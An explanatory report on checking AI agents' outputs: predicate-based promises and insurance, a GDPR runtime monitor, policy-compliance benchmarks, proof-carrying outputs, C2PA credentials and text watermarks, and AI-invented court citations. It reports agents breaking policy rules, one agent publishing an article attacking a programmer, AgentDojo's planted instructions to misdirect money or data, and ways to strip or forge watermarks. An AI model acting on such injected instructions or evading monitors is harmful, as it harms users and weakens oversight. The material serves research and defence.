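Whether a rule is objective also depends on what the software records. The rule "Cancel a booking only with the customer's agreement" is objective if the customer presses a button and the system stores her choice and the exact action she approved. If she types "fine, I suppose" into a chat, somebody has to judge whether she agreed.

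Hua and colleagues use this distinction to decide what an agent's provider (the company that runs the agent) can insure. The provider makes promises about objective rules and deposits money to back each one. Each promise has a predicate (such as "the agent emails only approved recipients"), settings (here, the list of approved recipients), a fixed payout and a reserve. The provider stores the payout amount and cryptographic fingerprints of the predicate and settings on a public blockchain, so it can't quietly weaken the promise later.

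While the agent works, software records its tool calls, their results and any permissions the user gives. A user who believes the agent broke a promise files a claim and puts down a bond. The provider then has three days to give the records to an independent verifier, who checks them against fingerprints stored during the session and runs the predicate on them. If the predicate shows a violation, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the provider keeps the bond.

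The scheme also pays if the provider delivers no records, delivers altered ones, or registered a predicate that fails to run. A payout is therefore not proof that the agent broke a rule. Hua and colleagues implemented five types of promise:

- no destructive action without permission
- no action outside an agreed scope
- no payment to an unapproved merchant or above a cap
- no data sent to a recipient off the list
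- no more than a set number or total amount of actions

The scheme can't pay for harm that only a person could recognise. In one incident that Hua and colleagues examined, an agent published an article attacking a programmer who had rejected its code. Records could show that the agent published it, but no predicate could determine whether the article was defamatory. Payouts are also fixed in advance, so a tenant who lost her flat over a premature refusal would receive the same as one who lost nothing. Setting payouts and reserves remains an open problem, as does preventing fraud in which a provider provokes violations in its own sessions and claims the reserve before real users can.

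Hua and colleagues applied such predicates to 709 agent runs, drawn from three benchmarks, that each contained at least one violation. The predicates caught 63.6% overall, but the share varied widely between benchmarks. On AgentDojo, where planted instructions are meant to make an agent send money or data to the wrong place, they caught 93%. On the customer-service tasks of τ³-bench, they caught 18%, because customers gave their consent and reasons in ordinary conversation. After the researchers added a step that stored approvals as structured records, the share on τ³-bench rose to 60%. In 81 of the 110 violating runs that the predicates still missed there, a verdict would have required knowing whether something the agent told the customer came from the customer or from a tool.

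With the added records, the predicates also raised false alarms on 22 of 298 clean runs. In one, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and typed in her address. The predicate checked only a structured list of recipients, and she wasn't on it.

### A monitor for data protection rules

Some rules depend on what happened earlier in a conversation, and a filter that examines one message at a time can't apply them. Kahani and colleagues built C-Trace, a monitor for four such rules in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It sits between an AI agent and its tools and records each run as a sequence of events: messages, tool calls, their results, consents and erasure requests. An extractor labels the personal data in each event, such as an email address or a date of birth. The monitor adds the event's purpose, which it takes mainly from a policy that assigns each tool to a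 declared purpose.

After every event, the monitor evaluates four predicates over the sequence so far. Write $C(e_i)$ for the categories of personal data in event $e_i$, $\Pi(e_i)$ for its purposes, and $L$ for purposes that need no consent because the policy treats them as legitimate interests. The consent predicate is

$$\forall i,\ c \in C(e_i),\ \pi \in \Pi(e_i):\quad \text{processes}(e_i, c) \wedge \pi \notin L \;\Rightarrow\; \exists j < i:\ e_j = \text{Consent}(\pi).$$

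In words, any use of personal data for a purpose outside $L$ needs earlier consent to that same purpose. Only the application's own opt-in mechanism can create a consent event. If a customer writes that she agreed to marketing yesterday, her message does not count as a consent event, and the monitor still blocks the marketing email.

If an event satisfies every predicate, the monitor forwards it. Otherwise, it blocks the event or, where the policy allows, removes the offending data and checks again. A separate audit log keeps the blocked events too.

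Kahani and colleagues tested the monitor on four agents, one each for a shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank. Each agent went through 400 dialogues designed to induce violations, 100 for each rule. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, set up not to refuse requests, to isolate the monitor's effect. The table gives the share of dialogues in which each agent broke the rule without the monitor.

| Rule | What the monitor requires | Violation | Rate without a monitor, across the four agents |
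|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | An earlier consent to the same purpose | Using data without consent | 50–100% |
| Purpose limitation | A purpose declared in the policy | Reusing data for an undeclared purpose | 49–73% |
| Data minimisation | Only the data needed for the purpose | Collecting too much | 42–90% |
| Erasure | No disclosure of a person's identifier after an erasure request | Disclosing it afterwards | 32–50% |

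A fixed decision procedure, separate from the monitor's predicates, checked whether any violations got past the monitor. For consent, it searched the events the monitor had allowed for a marketing action with no earlier marketing consent. With C-Trace running, the procedure found no violations, and the monitor blocked none of 400 harmless dialogues. Microsoft's Presidio, a tool that detects personal data in single messages, reduced excessive collection considerably but let nearly all the consent violations through.

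The zeros are limited evidence because these runs assumed that the extractor's labels were exact, and the decision procedure checked almost the same thing about the same events as the predicates did. Kahani and colleagues describe the result as a check of the predicate logic, not a guarantee for real use. When they made the extractor miss 10% of the data categories at random, the monitor missed up to 12% of violations, depending on the agent and the rule. When the extractor added wrong categories at the same rate, the monitor raised false alarms on up to 16% of harmless dialogues. At a rate of 50%, these maximums rose to 60% and 54%. Missed categories did not affect purpose limitation, because its predicate uses the purpose labels.

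Kahani and colleagues also gave a model judge the text of the GDPR articles, without the predicates, and asked it to label 251 of the violations. The judge agreed with the fixed procedure on 88% overall but on only 71% for consent, where the law is less clear about when an agent needs consent.

### How reliably agents follow a policy

Benchmarks measure how well an agent works under a written policy without an outside monitor to constrain it. The best-known series began with τ-bench, which the company Sierra launched in June 2024, according to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*. An agent receives a policy and tools, and serves a simulated customer. Some tasks in the later τ²-bench require the agent to refuse a request that would violate the policy, and others require it to make a permitted change correctly, as *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains.

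In the newer banking tasks, the agent isn't given the policy and has to find the rules in about 700 documents (*Learning on the Job*, 2026). *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reproduces the original results, in which the best agent that had to search solved 25.5% of the tasks. Even with the right documents supplied, the best score was 39.7%, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. Newer models do better. Qwen3.8 Max ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* at 51.3%, closely followed by Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3.

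An average score doesn't show whether an agent will treat the same case the same way twice. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of $k$ independent attempts. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a range of models 20 times on each of 507 tasks from five business areas, including retail, car insurance and staff support. The company policies were about 900 to 3,700 words long. A program checked the final state of the databases, including any changes the agent shouldn't have made.

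Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. Kimi K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but solved only 17.6% of tasks all 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, solved 89% of tasks at least once and 11% every time.

If every attempt by Opus 5 had the same independent 66.5% chance of success, 20 successes in a row would be very rare:

$$0.665^{20} \approx 0.0003.$$

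Opus 5 solved almost half the tasks every time, so its failures were concentrated in the rest, where it succeeded about 36% of the time. Kimi K3 failed at least once on more than four-fifths of the tasks, and on those it succeeded about 48% of the time. An office that wants to divide work between an agent and its caseworkers could try to identify the types of case that Opus 5 often gets wrong and keep them for people, but with Kimi K3 most types of case would sometimes go wrong.

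These scores measure work done under a policy, which isn't quite the same as compliance. An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule. Li and colleagues attribute 96% of Opus 5's failures to trouble with tools, such as not recovering from an error or a failed lookup, and only 2% to a wrong change in the database. An agent can also pass a task while breaking a rule that the benchmark doesn't check. For this reason, Hua and colleagues had three language models relabel runs from τ³-bench against the whole policy. They found at least one violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are small models, and stronger ones would probably break fewer rules, but an office that wants to measure compliance has to test each rule.

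### Where a compliance check goes wrong

A mistranslated rule is hard to notice because the program runs normally and gives the same wrong answer every time. Writing the rule twice only partly helps. Kahani and colleagues wrote their policy in Python, in Rego and in a temporal logic, and the Python version agreed with Rego on all 720 test sequences and with the logic on all 400. This is good evidence against programming slips, but all three versions use the same reading of the GDPR, so they would also agree if that reading were wrong. Lawyers could better test the reading by deciding a set of borderline cases before they see the program's answers. For the 14-day rule, these might include a refusal on the fourteenth day and an application with two missing documents that the office requested a week apart.

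Vague terms can make a rule hard to apply even when it contains an exact number. In one benchmark used by Hua and colleagues, a rule requires the agent to change its strategy after more than three identical requests, apparently to keep it from getting stuck in a loop. Their predicate counted every identical request, so it flagged an agent that had reread a document several times around a single edit. The three language models that labelled the runs didn't consider this a violation, but the human annotators did.

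Rules can also conflict. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines rules by taking the strictest applicable setting. An agent may use only the tools that every rule allows, and when it delegates work to another agent, the second agent inherits all the first agent's restrictions. In the paper's evaluation, the system intervened on 94.8% of policy-violating events, and agents still completed 86.9% of their tasks.

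This method works for rules that only restrict. But suppose the housing office must also decide every application within 21 days. The tenant applied on 24 February, so her deadline is 17 March, one day before the office may refuse. Without the payslip, it can't grant the benefit either. Blocking every decision would satisfy the 14-day rule and break the deadline, so someone with the authority must decide which rule takes priority. Benchmarks rarely include such cases. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can build customer-service agents from a client's documents. It deliberately uses consistent documents and acknowledges that real requirements often contradict each other or go unrecorded.

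Even a perfect predicate can give the wrong verdict if the facts it receives are false. Suppose the office's software marks a request as sent when the letter enters the print queue, and the printer has been broken for a week. Fifteen days later, the program permits the office to refuse tenants who never received a request. To find this error, the office would have to compare its records with what actually happened, for instance by counting the envelopes that leave the building or telephoning a few tenants, because studying the predicate would not reveal it.

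Finally, an agent can obey a bad rule. Suppose many employers take three weeks to issue a replacement payslip. The agent then refuses tenants who did everything they could. A caseworker who saw this problem ten times in a week might make exceptions or complain to her manager, but the agent applies the rule to every tenant. The check correctly marks each refusal "compliant", so the remedy is to change the rule.

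### A proof for every decision

In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) work out in detail how to attach a proof of compliance to each output, an approach Hasan also recommends. They call this proof-carrying output. It extends proof-carrying code, an older technique in which a program's supplier proves that the program satisfies the recipient's safety policy.

A named authority publishes a predicate $\varphi$ that a program can always decide. For signed inputs $x$ and an output $y$, the output complies exactly when

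$$\varphi(x, y) = 1.$$

The AI system returns $y$ together with a proof of this equation, and an independent proof checker validates it. Before acting on the decision, the organisation records a cryptographic commitment in a ledger from which it can't delete entries. The commitment fixes the question, the rule, the output, the proof, the version of the checker and the time, without revealing them. At an audit, the organisation discloses the proof, and the auditor can confirm that it existed before the decision took effect. Avni and colleagues built examples for tax computation, self-driving vehicles and the transparency of recommendations.

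For the 14-day rule, the proof would give the arrival date or request date of each document and show that enough days had passed. An auditor with the same facts could run the predicate again, so the proof adds little here. The ledger adds more, because the office couldn't later substitute another version of the rule or deny relying on the facts it had used. Avni and colleagues also regard this accountability layer as their main contribution to security. Proofs are more useful when evaluating the rule directly would take a long time. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes short certificates for an agent's actions that wouldn't depend on how the agent works inside.

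Avni and colleagues set out the main limits of the proof. It covers only rules that fit certain decidable forms of logic, so it can't show that a letter is respectful. It doesn't establish that the inputs are authentic, so a valid proof could rest on a request that was never sent. It also doesn't establish that $\varphi$ is correct, or that the decision complies with any other rules that apply to the case. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) similarly states that its proof certificates don't replace legal judgement. If a court later held that the 14 days start when the tenant receives the request, every proof the office had stored would remain mathematically valid, but some of its refusals would have gone out too early.

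## Checking where content came from: signed metadata and watermarks

The check of the 14-day rule used the housing office's own records. A file from outside has no such record unless somebody attached one. Suppose a tenant complains about damp and sends a photo of mould on her ceiling. The caseworker wants to know whether the photo came from a camera or an image generator, but may not be able to tell by looking closely.

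Provenance checks mostly rely on signed metadata and watermarks. Signed metadata is a statement stored in the file alongside the content, while a watermark is a pattern in the content itself that a detector with the key can find. Metadata can hold a detailed history but is easy to lose. Watermarks are harder to separate from the content, but they often show little more than that a certain company's AI was involved.

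### A Content Credential, step by step

The main standard for signed metadata is *Content Credentials*, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The technical name for a Content Credential is a manifest.

If the tenant's phone supports the standard, its software writes a list of statements, called assertions, when she takes the photo. One assertion might name the device and another the time. A third holds a hash of the picture. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a feasible way to make a second picture with the same hash, so the assertion fits this picture and no other. (The manifest usually sits inside the image file, so the hash has to leave out the part of the file that holds the manifest.)

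The software then lists the assertions, each with its own hash, in a record called the claim, and signs the claim with a private key. This one signature protects both the assertions and the picture, because the claim contains the assertions' hashes and one of the assertions contains a hash of the picture.

Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but the key by itself doesn't show who owns it. A certificate connects the key to a name, such as the phone's manufacturer. Certificate authorities issue these certificates, and C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. Certificates expire, and authorities can revoke them, so the phone can also get a trusted time-stamp showing when the signature was made.

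The caseworker opens the photo in a validator, a program that checks manifests. The validator does the following:

1. It checks the signature on the claim with the public key in the certificate.
2. It traces the certificate back to an authority on the trust list and checks that the certificate was valid, and not revoked, at the time of signing.
3. It recomputes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the one in the claim.
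4. It recomputes the hash of the picture and compares it with the one in the assertion.
5. It shows the caseworker the assertions and the name of the signer.

If the fourth step fails, the picture no longer matches what the phone signed. If the second step fails because no listed authority issued the certificate, the file may be intact, but the caseworker can't tell who signed it. If every step succeeds, she knows that a holder of this certificate's key made these statements about exactly this picture. C2PA deliberately doesn't check whether the statements are true. Its white paper explains that validation shows only that provenance information is well-formed (C2PA, 2025).

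If the tenant crops the photo in an editor that supports the standard, the editor adds a new manifest that can refer to the old one. C2PA recommends a new manifest only for significant events, such as creating or exporting a file, and requires a note of any removed assertion. Only the newest manifest's hash can match the current picture, so the caseworker depends on the editor's record of what changed between the old picture and the new one. If the editor recorded a crop but not the mould that somebody painted in, the whole chain would still validate.

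### How SynthID-Text marks a text

Text pasted into an email can't carry metadata, so any mark has to be in the words. The best-known method is SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random. SynthID-Text replaces the source of the randomness. A function takes a secret key, the preceding few tokens and a candidate next token, and returns a series of scores, each 0 or 1 (30 scores in the standard setup). The scores look random, but anyone with the key can recompute them.

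The scores decide a knockout tournament between words. The software draws the entrants according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely word enters many times and an unlikely one rarely. In the first round, entrants meet in pairs and the one with the higher first score wins, with ties broken at random. The second round uses the second score, and so on until one word remains. Thirty rounds would need more than a billion entrants, so in practice the software calculates each word's chance of winning without running the matches.

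Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" would both do. Suppose each has a probability of one half, and take a tournament with two entrants and one round. Half the time both entrants are the same word, and the winner's score averages 0.5, as it would without a watermark. The rest of the time the winner has the better of two coin flips, which averages 0.75. Overall, the average is 0.625. If the candidates have probabilities $p_i$, the same reasoning gives

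$$\text{average winning score} = \frac12 + \frac14\Big(1-\sum_i p_i^2\Big).$$

The last term measures how much choice the model had. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", the word "Mathematica" has a probability close to 1, so the term is close to zero and the word carries almost no watermark. Code has a weaker watermark than prose for the same reason, though comments give the model some choice. In a full tournament, later rounds add less than early ones because more of the remaining candidates are the same word.

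The tournament needn't make the writing worse. A word with probability $p$ fills both places with probability $p^2$, and fills one of them with probability $2p(1-p)$, in which case it wins half the time. Averaged over all possible keys, its chance of winning is therefore

$$p^2 + \tfrac12\cdot 2p(1-p) = p,$$

the same as without the watermark. Google DeepMind also tested the method on part of the traffic to its Gemini models and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When Anthropic adopted the method, some people claimed that it would degrade Claude's writing, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that experts reject this.

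### Reading the mark

To check a text, the detector needs the key but not the model. It recomputes every token's scores and averages them. In text without this watermark, the scores behave like coin flips and average about 0.5. In watermarked text, the average is higher because the winning tokens tend to have high scores.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens with 30 scores each, 6,000 in all, and they average 0.53. That seems close to 0.5, but the average of 6,000 independent fair coin flips has a standard error of only $0.5/\sqrt{6000}$, or about 0.0065. The text therefore lies

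$$z = \frac{0.53-0.50}{0.5/\sqrt{6000}} \approx 4.6$$

standard errors above chance. An unmarked text would score this high about once in 600,000 times.

The calculation assumes that the scores are independent, but repetition breaks this assumption. If a phrase occurs twice, the second occurrence mostly repeats the same scores, which add no evidence. If every passage in the text appeared twice, there would be only 3,000 separate scores. The same average would then be 3.3 standard errors above chance, and about one in 2,000 unmarked texts would score this high. A good detector therefore counts a repeated passage only once, which matters for official letters full of stock phrases.

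Short texts give a weak signal because the standard error is larger. At the same average of 0.53, a 50-token text is only 2.3 standard errors above chance, a score that about one in 100 unmarked texts would reach. Factual texts give a weak signal because the average is lower. If 200 tokens of dry facts average 0.51, they are 1.5 standard errors above chance, and the text would have to be nine times as long to give as strong a signal as 200 tokens averaging 0.53. The letter granting a tenant 340 euros a month is both short and factual, so its signal would be weak for both reasons.

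These figures measure how often an unmarked text would look marked. The probability that a flagged text is really marked also depends on how common marked texts are, as with the alarms about dangerous letters. Light editing leaves most of the signal in place, but a complete rewrite removes it.

Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes a version that detects the watermark with a trained classifier instead of simple averaging. Google DeepMind also released SynthID Text for use with open models, but anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark off.

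### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, makes marking AI-generated content a legal duty in the European Union. The provider, which develops an AI system and markets it under its own brand, must mark the system's text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-made. El Español's *Etiquetar la IA* (2026) stresses that providers must do both. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, must visibly label deepfakes, as well as any AI-written text that it publishes to inform people about matters of public interest.

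Providers whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, and that deadline has now passed. According to *Label Me This* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Jones Walker, fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The law doesn't prescribe a technique, but it requires whatever is used to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible. The usual way to comply is to follow a voluntary code that independent experts completed in June 2026, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). The Code concludes that no single technique meets all four requirements, so it asks for both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Text in a PDF or Word file needs both. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the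 Code requires only a watermark, even though it may be less reliable there. Very short text is exempt, and the Code expects a watermark on plain text of more than 200 tokens.

The Code uses the term "signed metadata" without naming a standard, but IPTC, a standards body for the news media, takes parts of the Code to refer to C2PA. The Code calls for low error rates without giving a figure, and companies test their marks against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July. A provider that doesn't sign has to convince national authorities that its own method is good enough.

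A signatory must also offer a detector for its marks, usually for free. At present, each company's watermark has its own key, so a fact-checker would have to try one detector after another, and each would add to the chance of wrongly flagging an unmarked text. If each of 20 detectors wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts, independently of the others, about 18% of unmarked texts would be flagged by at least one detector. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for example through a public signpost in the content that a program can read to find the right detector.

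In November the Commission published 43 pages of non-binding guidelines on Article 50. El Español reports that they exclude source code, simple editing assistance and content that passes only between machines from the marking duty. Jones Walker points out that deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden marks to meet their own duty to label, because readers can't perceive those marks. Text is exempt from the labelling duty if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The review must at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling isn't enough.

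A tenant's award letter doesn't need a label under the rule on published text, because the housing office doesn't publish it. A leaflet about benefit rules that the agent wrote for the whole city would probably need one, unless someone at the office had checked it properly and taken responsibility for it.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Under an amendment of October 2025, its duties for providers start on 2 August 2026 and apply to generators with more than a million monthly users. These providers must include a hidden disclosure of the provider, the system and the time in their output, offer users a visible label, and give the public a free detection tool. From 2027, large online platforms must show users the provenance data that comes with a file.

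### Marking in practice: Claude and others

Anthropic signed the Code and began marking Claude's output in August 2026. It uses a version of SynthID-Text for text and Content Credentials for files. It applies both worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from the old Opus 3 to the recent Fable 5.2. The watermark may be unreliable on six of the older models if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Text watermarks also apply when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but Content Credentials depend on whether the platform lets Claude create files.

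Anyone can check a file for Claude's Content Credential with a free tool. The text detector is open only to organisations that Anthropic has approved, such as regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and European civil society groups, and to some companies that have to check their own output. A tenant wondering about her letter couldn't use it. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) objects that the law promises people clear information, but most of them can't use the detectors.

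The Code allows this restriction for plain text because weak results could mislead people who don't know how to interpret them. It also warns that uncontrolled access to a detector can endanger the watermark, presumably because an attacker could keep changing a text until the detector no longer found the mark. Both reasons are sensible, and the restriction is meant to end once better detectors exist. For now, though, a reader who doubts where a text came from has to find an approved organisation willing to check it.

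Anthropic claims only that a detected watermark means Claude was probably involved at some point. The watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, or who the author is. For example, a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word, even though the ideas are someone else's. Proving that a particular model ran on a particular input takes other methods.

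Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press offices could mark their press releases as AI-made just by having Claude clean up, translate or format them. This is right for translations, but a proofread text would often not be identified as AI-made, because the watermark attaches only to the few words that Claude changed. But the Content Credential of an image or other supported file can record that Claude processed it, however small the change was.

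Other companies combine similar tools. Hamit (2026), in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, reports that Google has signed the Code and is developing marks based on SynthID and Content Credentials, though the company warns that overlapping labels could confuse people. Meta puts an "AI Info" label on Facebook and Instagram posts when it detects standard marks or when users say they used AI. TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos, using creators' disclosures, detection systems, Content Credentials and watermarks. A platform that relies on marks and disclosures will miss AI-generated content if its maker removes the marks and doesn't disclose using AI.

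### Detectors without a key

Companies such as Pangram sell detectors that need no watermark key and instead look for patterns common in AI writing, such as certain words and sentence structures. These detectors can examine text from any model, watermarked or not. With a watermark detector, one can calculate how often unmarked text would reach a given score, but a keyless detector's error rate has to be measured on texts of known origin. That rate may be different for new models or for writers who weren't in the tests.

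The drafters of the Code judged keyless detection, which they call forensic detection, not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements, so signatories may offer it only as an extra. This seems too pessimistic about the best products for text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared several detectors on texts of known origin and found that Pangram's error rates were close to zero. But in 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged more than half of the essays as AI-made. Detectors have improved since then, but an office that wants to use one on tenants' letters should first test it on letters from people like its tenants.

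### When the marks fail

Metadata often disappears by accident. ChannelNews' *AI Act* lists exports, conversions, screenshots and reposting as causes. If the tenant sends the office a screenshot of her photo, the screenshot shows the same mould but lacks the phone's credential. C2PA offers a partial remedy called a soft binding. The maker stores the manifest in an online repository and links the picture to it by a watermark or a fingerprint (a set of features that similar copies share). A validator can then find the manifest from the picture alone, but only if somebody stored it.

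A missing mark is weak evidence that a person made something. Suppose half the texts a fact-checker receives are AI-written, and her detectors find marks in 40% of those and in none of the human-written texts. Of every 100 texts, 50 are human-written and unmarked and 30 are AI-written and unmarked, so the chance that an unmarked text is AI-written is 30 in 80, or about 38%. For most texts, the right verdict when the detectors find no mark is therefore "undetermined".

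A valid signature can also cover false information. In 2025 Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera. That September, a photographer showed that he could load a picture without credentials into the camera's multiple-exposure mode and have the camera sign the result as its own photograph. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. The cryptography had worked as intended, but the camera's software had recorded false information about where the picture came from.

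Revoking certificates is also an imprecise remedy, because the validator checks whether a certificate was valid at the time of signing. If the revocation takes effect only from the day the misuse was discovered, earlier fakes still pass. Backdating it to the day the certificate was issued makes genuine photos fail too.

Signed metadata and watermarks can also contradict each other. Suppose someone generates a picture of a mouldy ceiling, and the generator adds a watermark. He removes the metadata, crops the picture in ordinary editing software and exports it with a new Content Credential that mentions only the crop. The signature is valid, and the hash matches because the software computed it from the watermarked picture. C2PA allows provenance to be incomplete and a new credential to start later in a file's life. The metadata check now finds a valid record that doesn't mention AI, while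 the watermark check identifies the picture as AI-generated.

Neither result should automatically override the other. The watermark may have exposed a disguised fake. It could also be a false alarm, or somebody may have copied it onto a genuine photo to discredit it, an attack that the Code tells providers to test for. The caseworker's verdict should be undetermined until she finds out more, perhaps by asking for the original file or visiting the flat. The Code helps a little by requiring detection results to show, where feasible, which kind of mark they are based on. If a tool combined both results into a single answer, she wouldn't see the conflict.

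### The privacy objection

Some people worry that marks could reveal more than whether AI was used. Suppose an employee uses an AI model to translate a memo and leaks the translation to a newspaper. If the watermark contained her account number, her employer might be able to trace her. A photo's credential might record the device and the time, which could endanger someone who photographs police violence.

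Anthropic says its watermark carries no identifying information and nobody can recover the user, the organisation or the chat from the mark or its key. C2PA wants its members to let people control what a credential records, and assertions can be removed later. The Code encourages providers to record more about a file's origin, but without private information. It also requires detectors to delete submitted content as soon as the check ends.

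This is a good reply for the current design, but outsiders have to take part of it on trust. A provider could give each customer a different key, and nobody without the keys could detect this from the text. An auditor with access to the system could confirm that a single key serves everyone. Even without a watermark, a provider that stores its users' chats could search them for the leaked translation, so the employee's safety depends at least as much on what the provider stores as on the watermark.

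### What labels do to belief

Hidden marks help readers only if someone turns them into a message, which readers may misunderstand. Many take the label "made with AI" as a comment on whether something is true rather than how it was made. Altay and Gilardi tested this in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants found headlines with an AI label less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false". Participants apparently assumed that an AI had written the whole article without supervision.

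Labeling text as AI-written doesn't necessarily make it less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Most participants believed the label when it named an AI as the author, yet the arguments changed their views about as much with the label as without it. The two results are compatible, since a reader can doubt a bare headline because of its source and still find an argument convincing on its merits.

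A label on some items can also change how people see the rest. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) called this the implied truth effect. In one experiment, people who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. Another group saw warnings on some of the false headlines, and was willing to share 16.1% of those with a warning and 36.2% of those without. People seemed to take a missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the headline.

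The study tested warnings that headlines were false, so Jones Walker is right to say only that AI labels might work in a similar way. If they do, honest labelling would make unlabelled fakes more believable, and people who set out to deceive are the least likely to add a label. When Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared, because a headline without a mark no longer looked as if it had passed a check. The equivalent for pictures would be Content Credentials on genuine photos, but as long as most cameras don't add them, a genuine photo of a mouldy ceiling will usually have no mark.

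## Checking what an output is based on

A watermark can show that an AI model probably helped write a letter, but not where its facts came from. Suppose the housing agent writes to a tenant, "According to the tax office's record, you earn 1,450 euros a month." The housing office can check whether that record exists, whether it gives that figure, whether the agent took the figure from it, and whether the agent was entitled to use it.

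A citation can pass some of these checks and fail others. In the earlier example, the agent cited the tax record but copied the matching figure from the tenant's application form. The record exists and supports the figure, but the agent didn't use it. If the agent had read the record without the consent the law requires, its sentence would be accurate and honest, but the office should never have had the information.

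| Question | Usual verifier | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: is there such a source? | A lookup in a catalogue or database | Whether the source says this |
| Support: does the source say this? | A person or model that reads both texts | Whether the system used the source |
| Use: did the system draw on it? | Retrieval logs, or tests that remove or change the source | Whether the system was entitled to use it |
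| Entitlement: was the system allowed to use it? | Licences, contracts and consent records | Whether the source is right |

### Invented court cases

Existence is the easiest of the four to check, and courts have had the most trouble with it. To check a legal citation, a program looks up the volume and page in the law reports and compares the name of the case there with the name in the citation, because some false citations lead to a real case with a different name. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* lists these separately from citations to cases that don't exist. A failed lookup doesn't always mean the case was invented, since no database holds every judgment. Searching for the case name in ordinary text is even less reliable, because judges quote the invented cases they condemn, and the name may therefore appear in a genuine ruling.

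Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 1,398 in early May 2026. By late October it held more than 2,000 (Ott, *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work*, 2026).

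Growth may have slowed. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) describes new research that found fewer such cases worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The database's totals are consistent with this, as it gained almost 700 decisions in a little over four months, then somewhat more than 600 in nearly six. But the database adds older rulings as they come to light, so the counts for recent quarters could still rise.

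National counts of court cases involving AI hallucinations are well above those for 2025. The United States had 574 cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Droit-inc, 2026) reports that Canadian courts and tribunals issued 146 such decisions from January to September, after 104 in 2025 and 8 in 2024, and that 230 of the 284 Canadian decisions known by early November involved non-existent cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

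These counts depend on how many people draft with AI, how many check the result, and how often a judge notices an error and writes about it, so they aren't error rates for AI models. Most of the entries in Charlotin's database for late April and early May 2026 list the AI tool only as "implied". Direct tests of models are better evidence on whether the technology has improved, and Princeton CITP found that rates of invented legal citations were not consistently falling across GPT models. Specialised products make these errors too. Charlotin's entries for April include invented cases attributed to CoCounsel and to LexisNexis's Protégé, both made for legal research.

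Automatic lookup would catch many of these errors, but far from all. The company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 documented errors. According to Legal Reader's summary, 53% were citations to cases that don't exist, 26% misrepresented a real case, and 20% attributed words to a judge that the judgment doesn't contain. Almost half would therefore have passed a check that only confirmed the case existed. A single brief in the Maine case *Fuller v. Hyde School* had one error of each kind, and the court struck it out.

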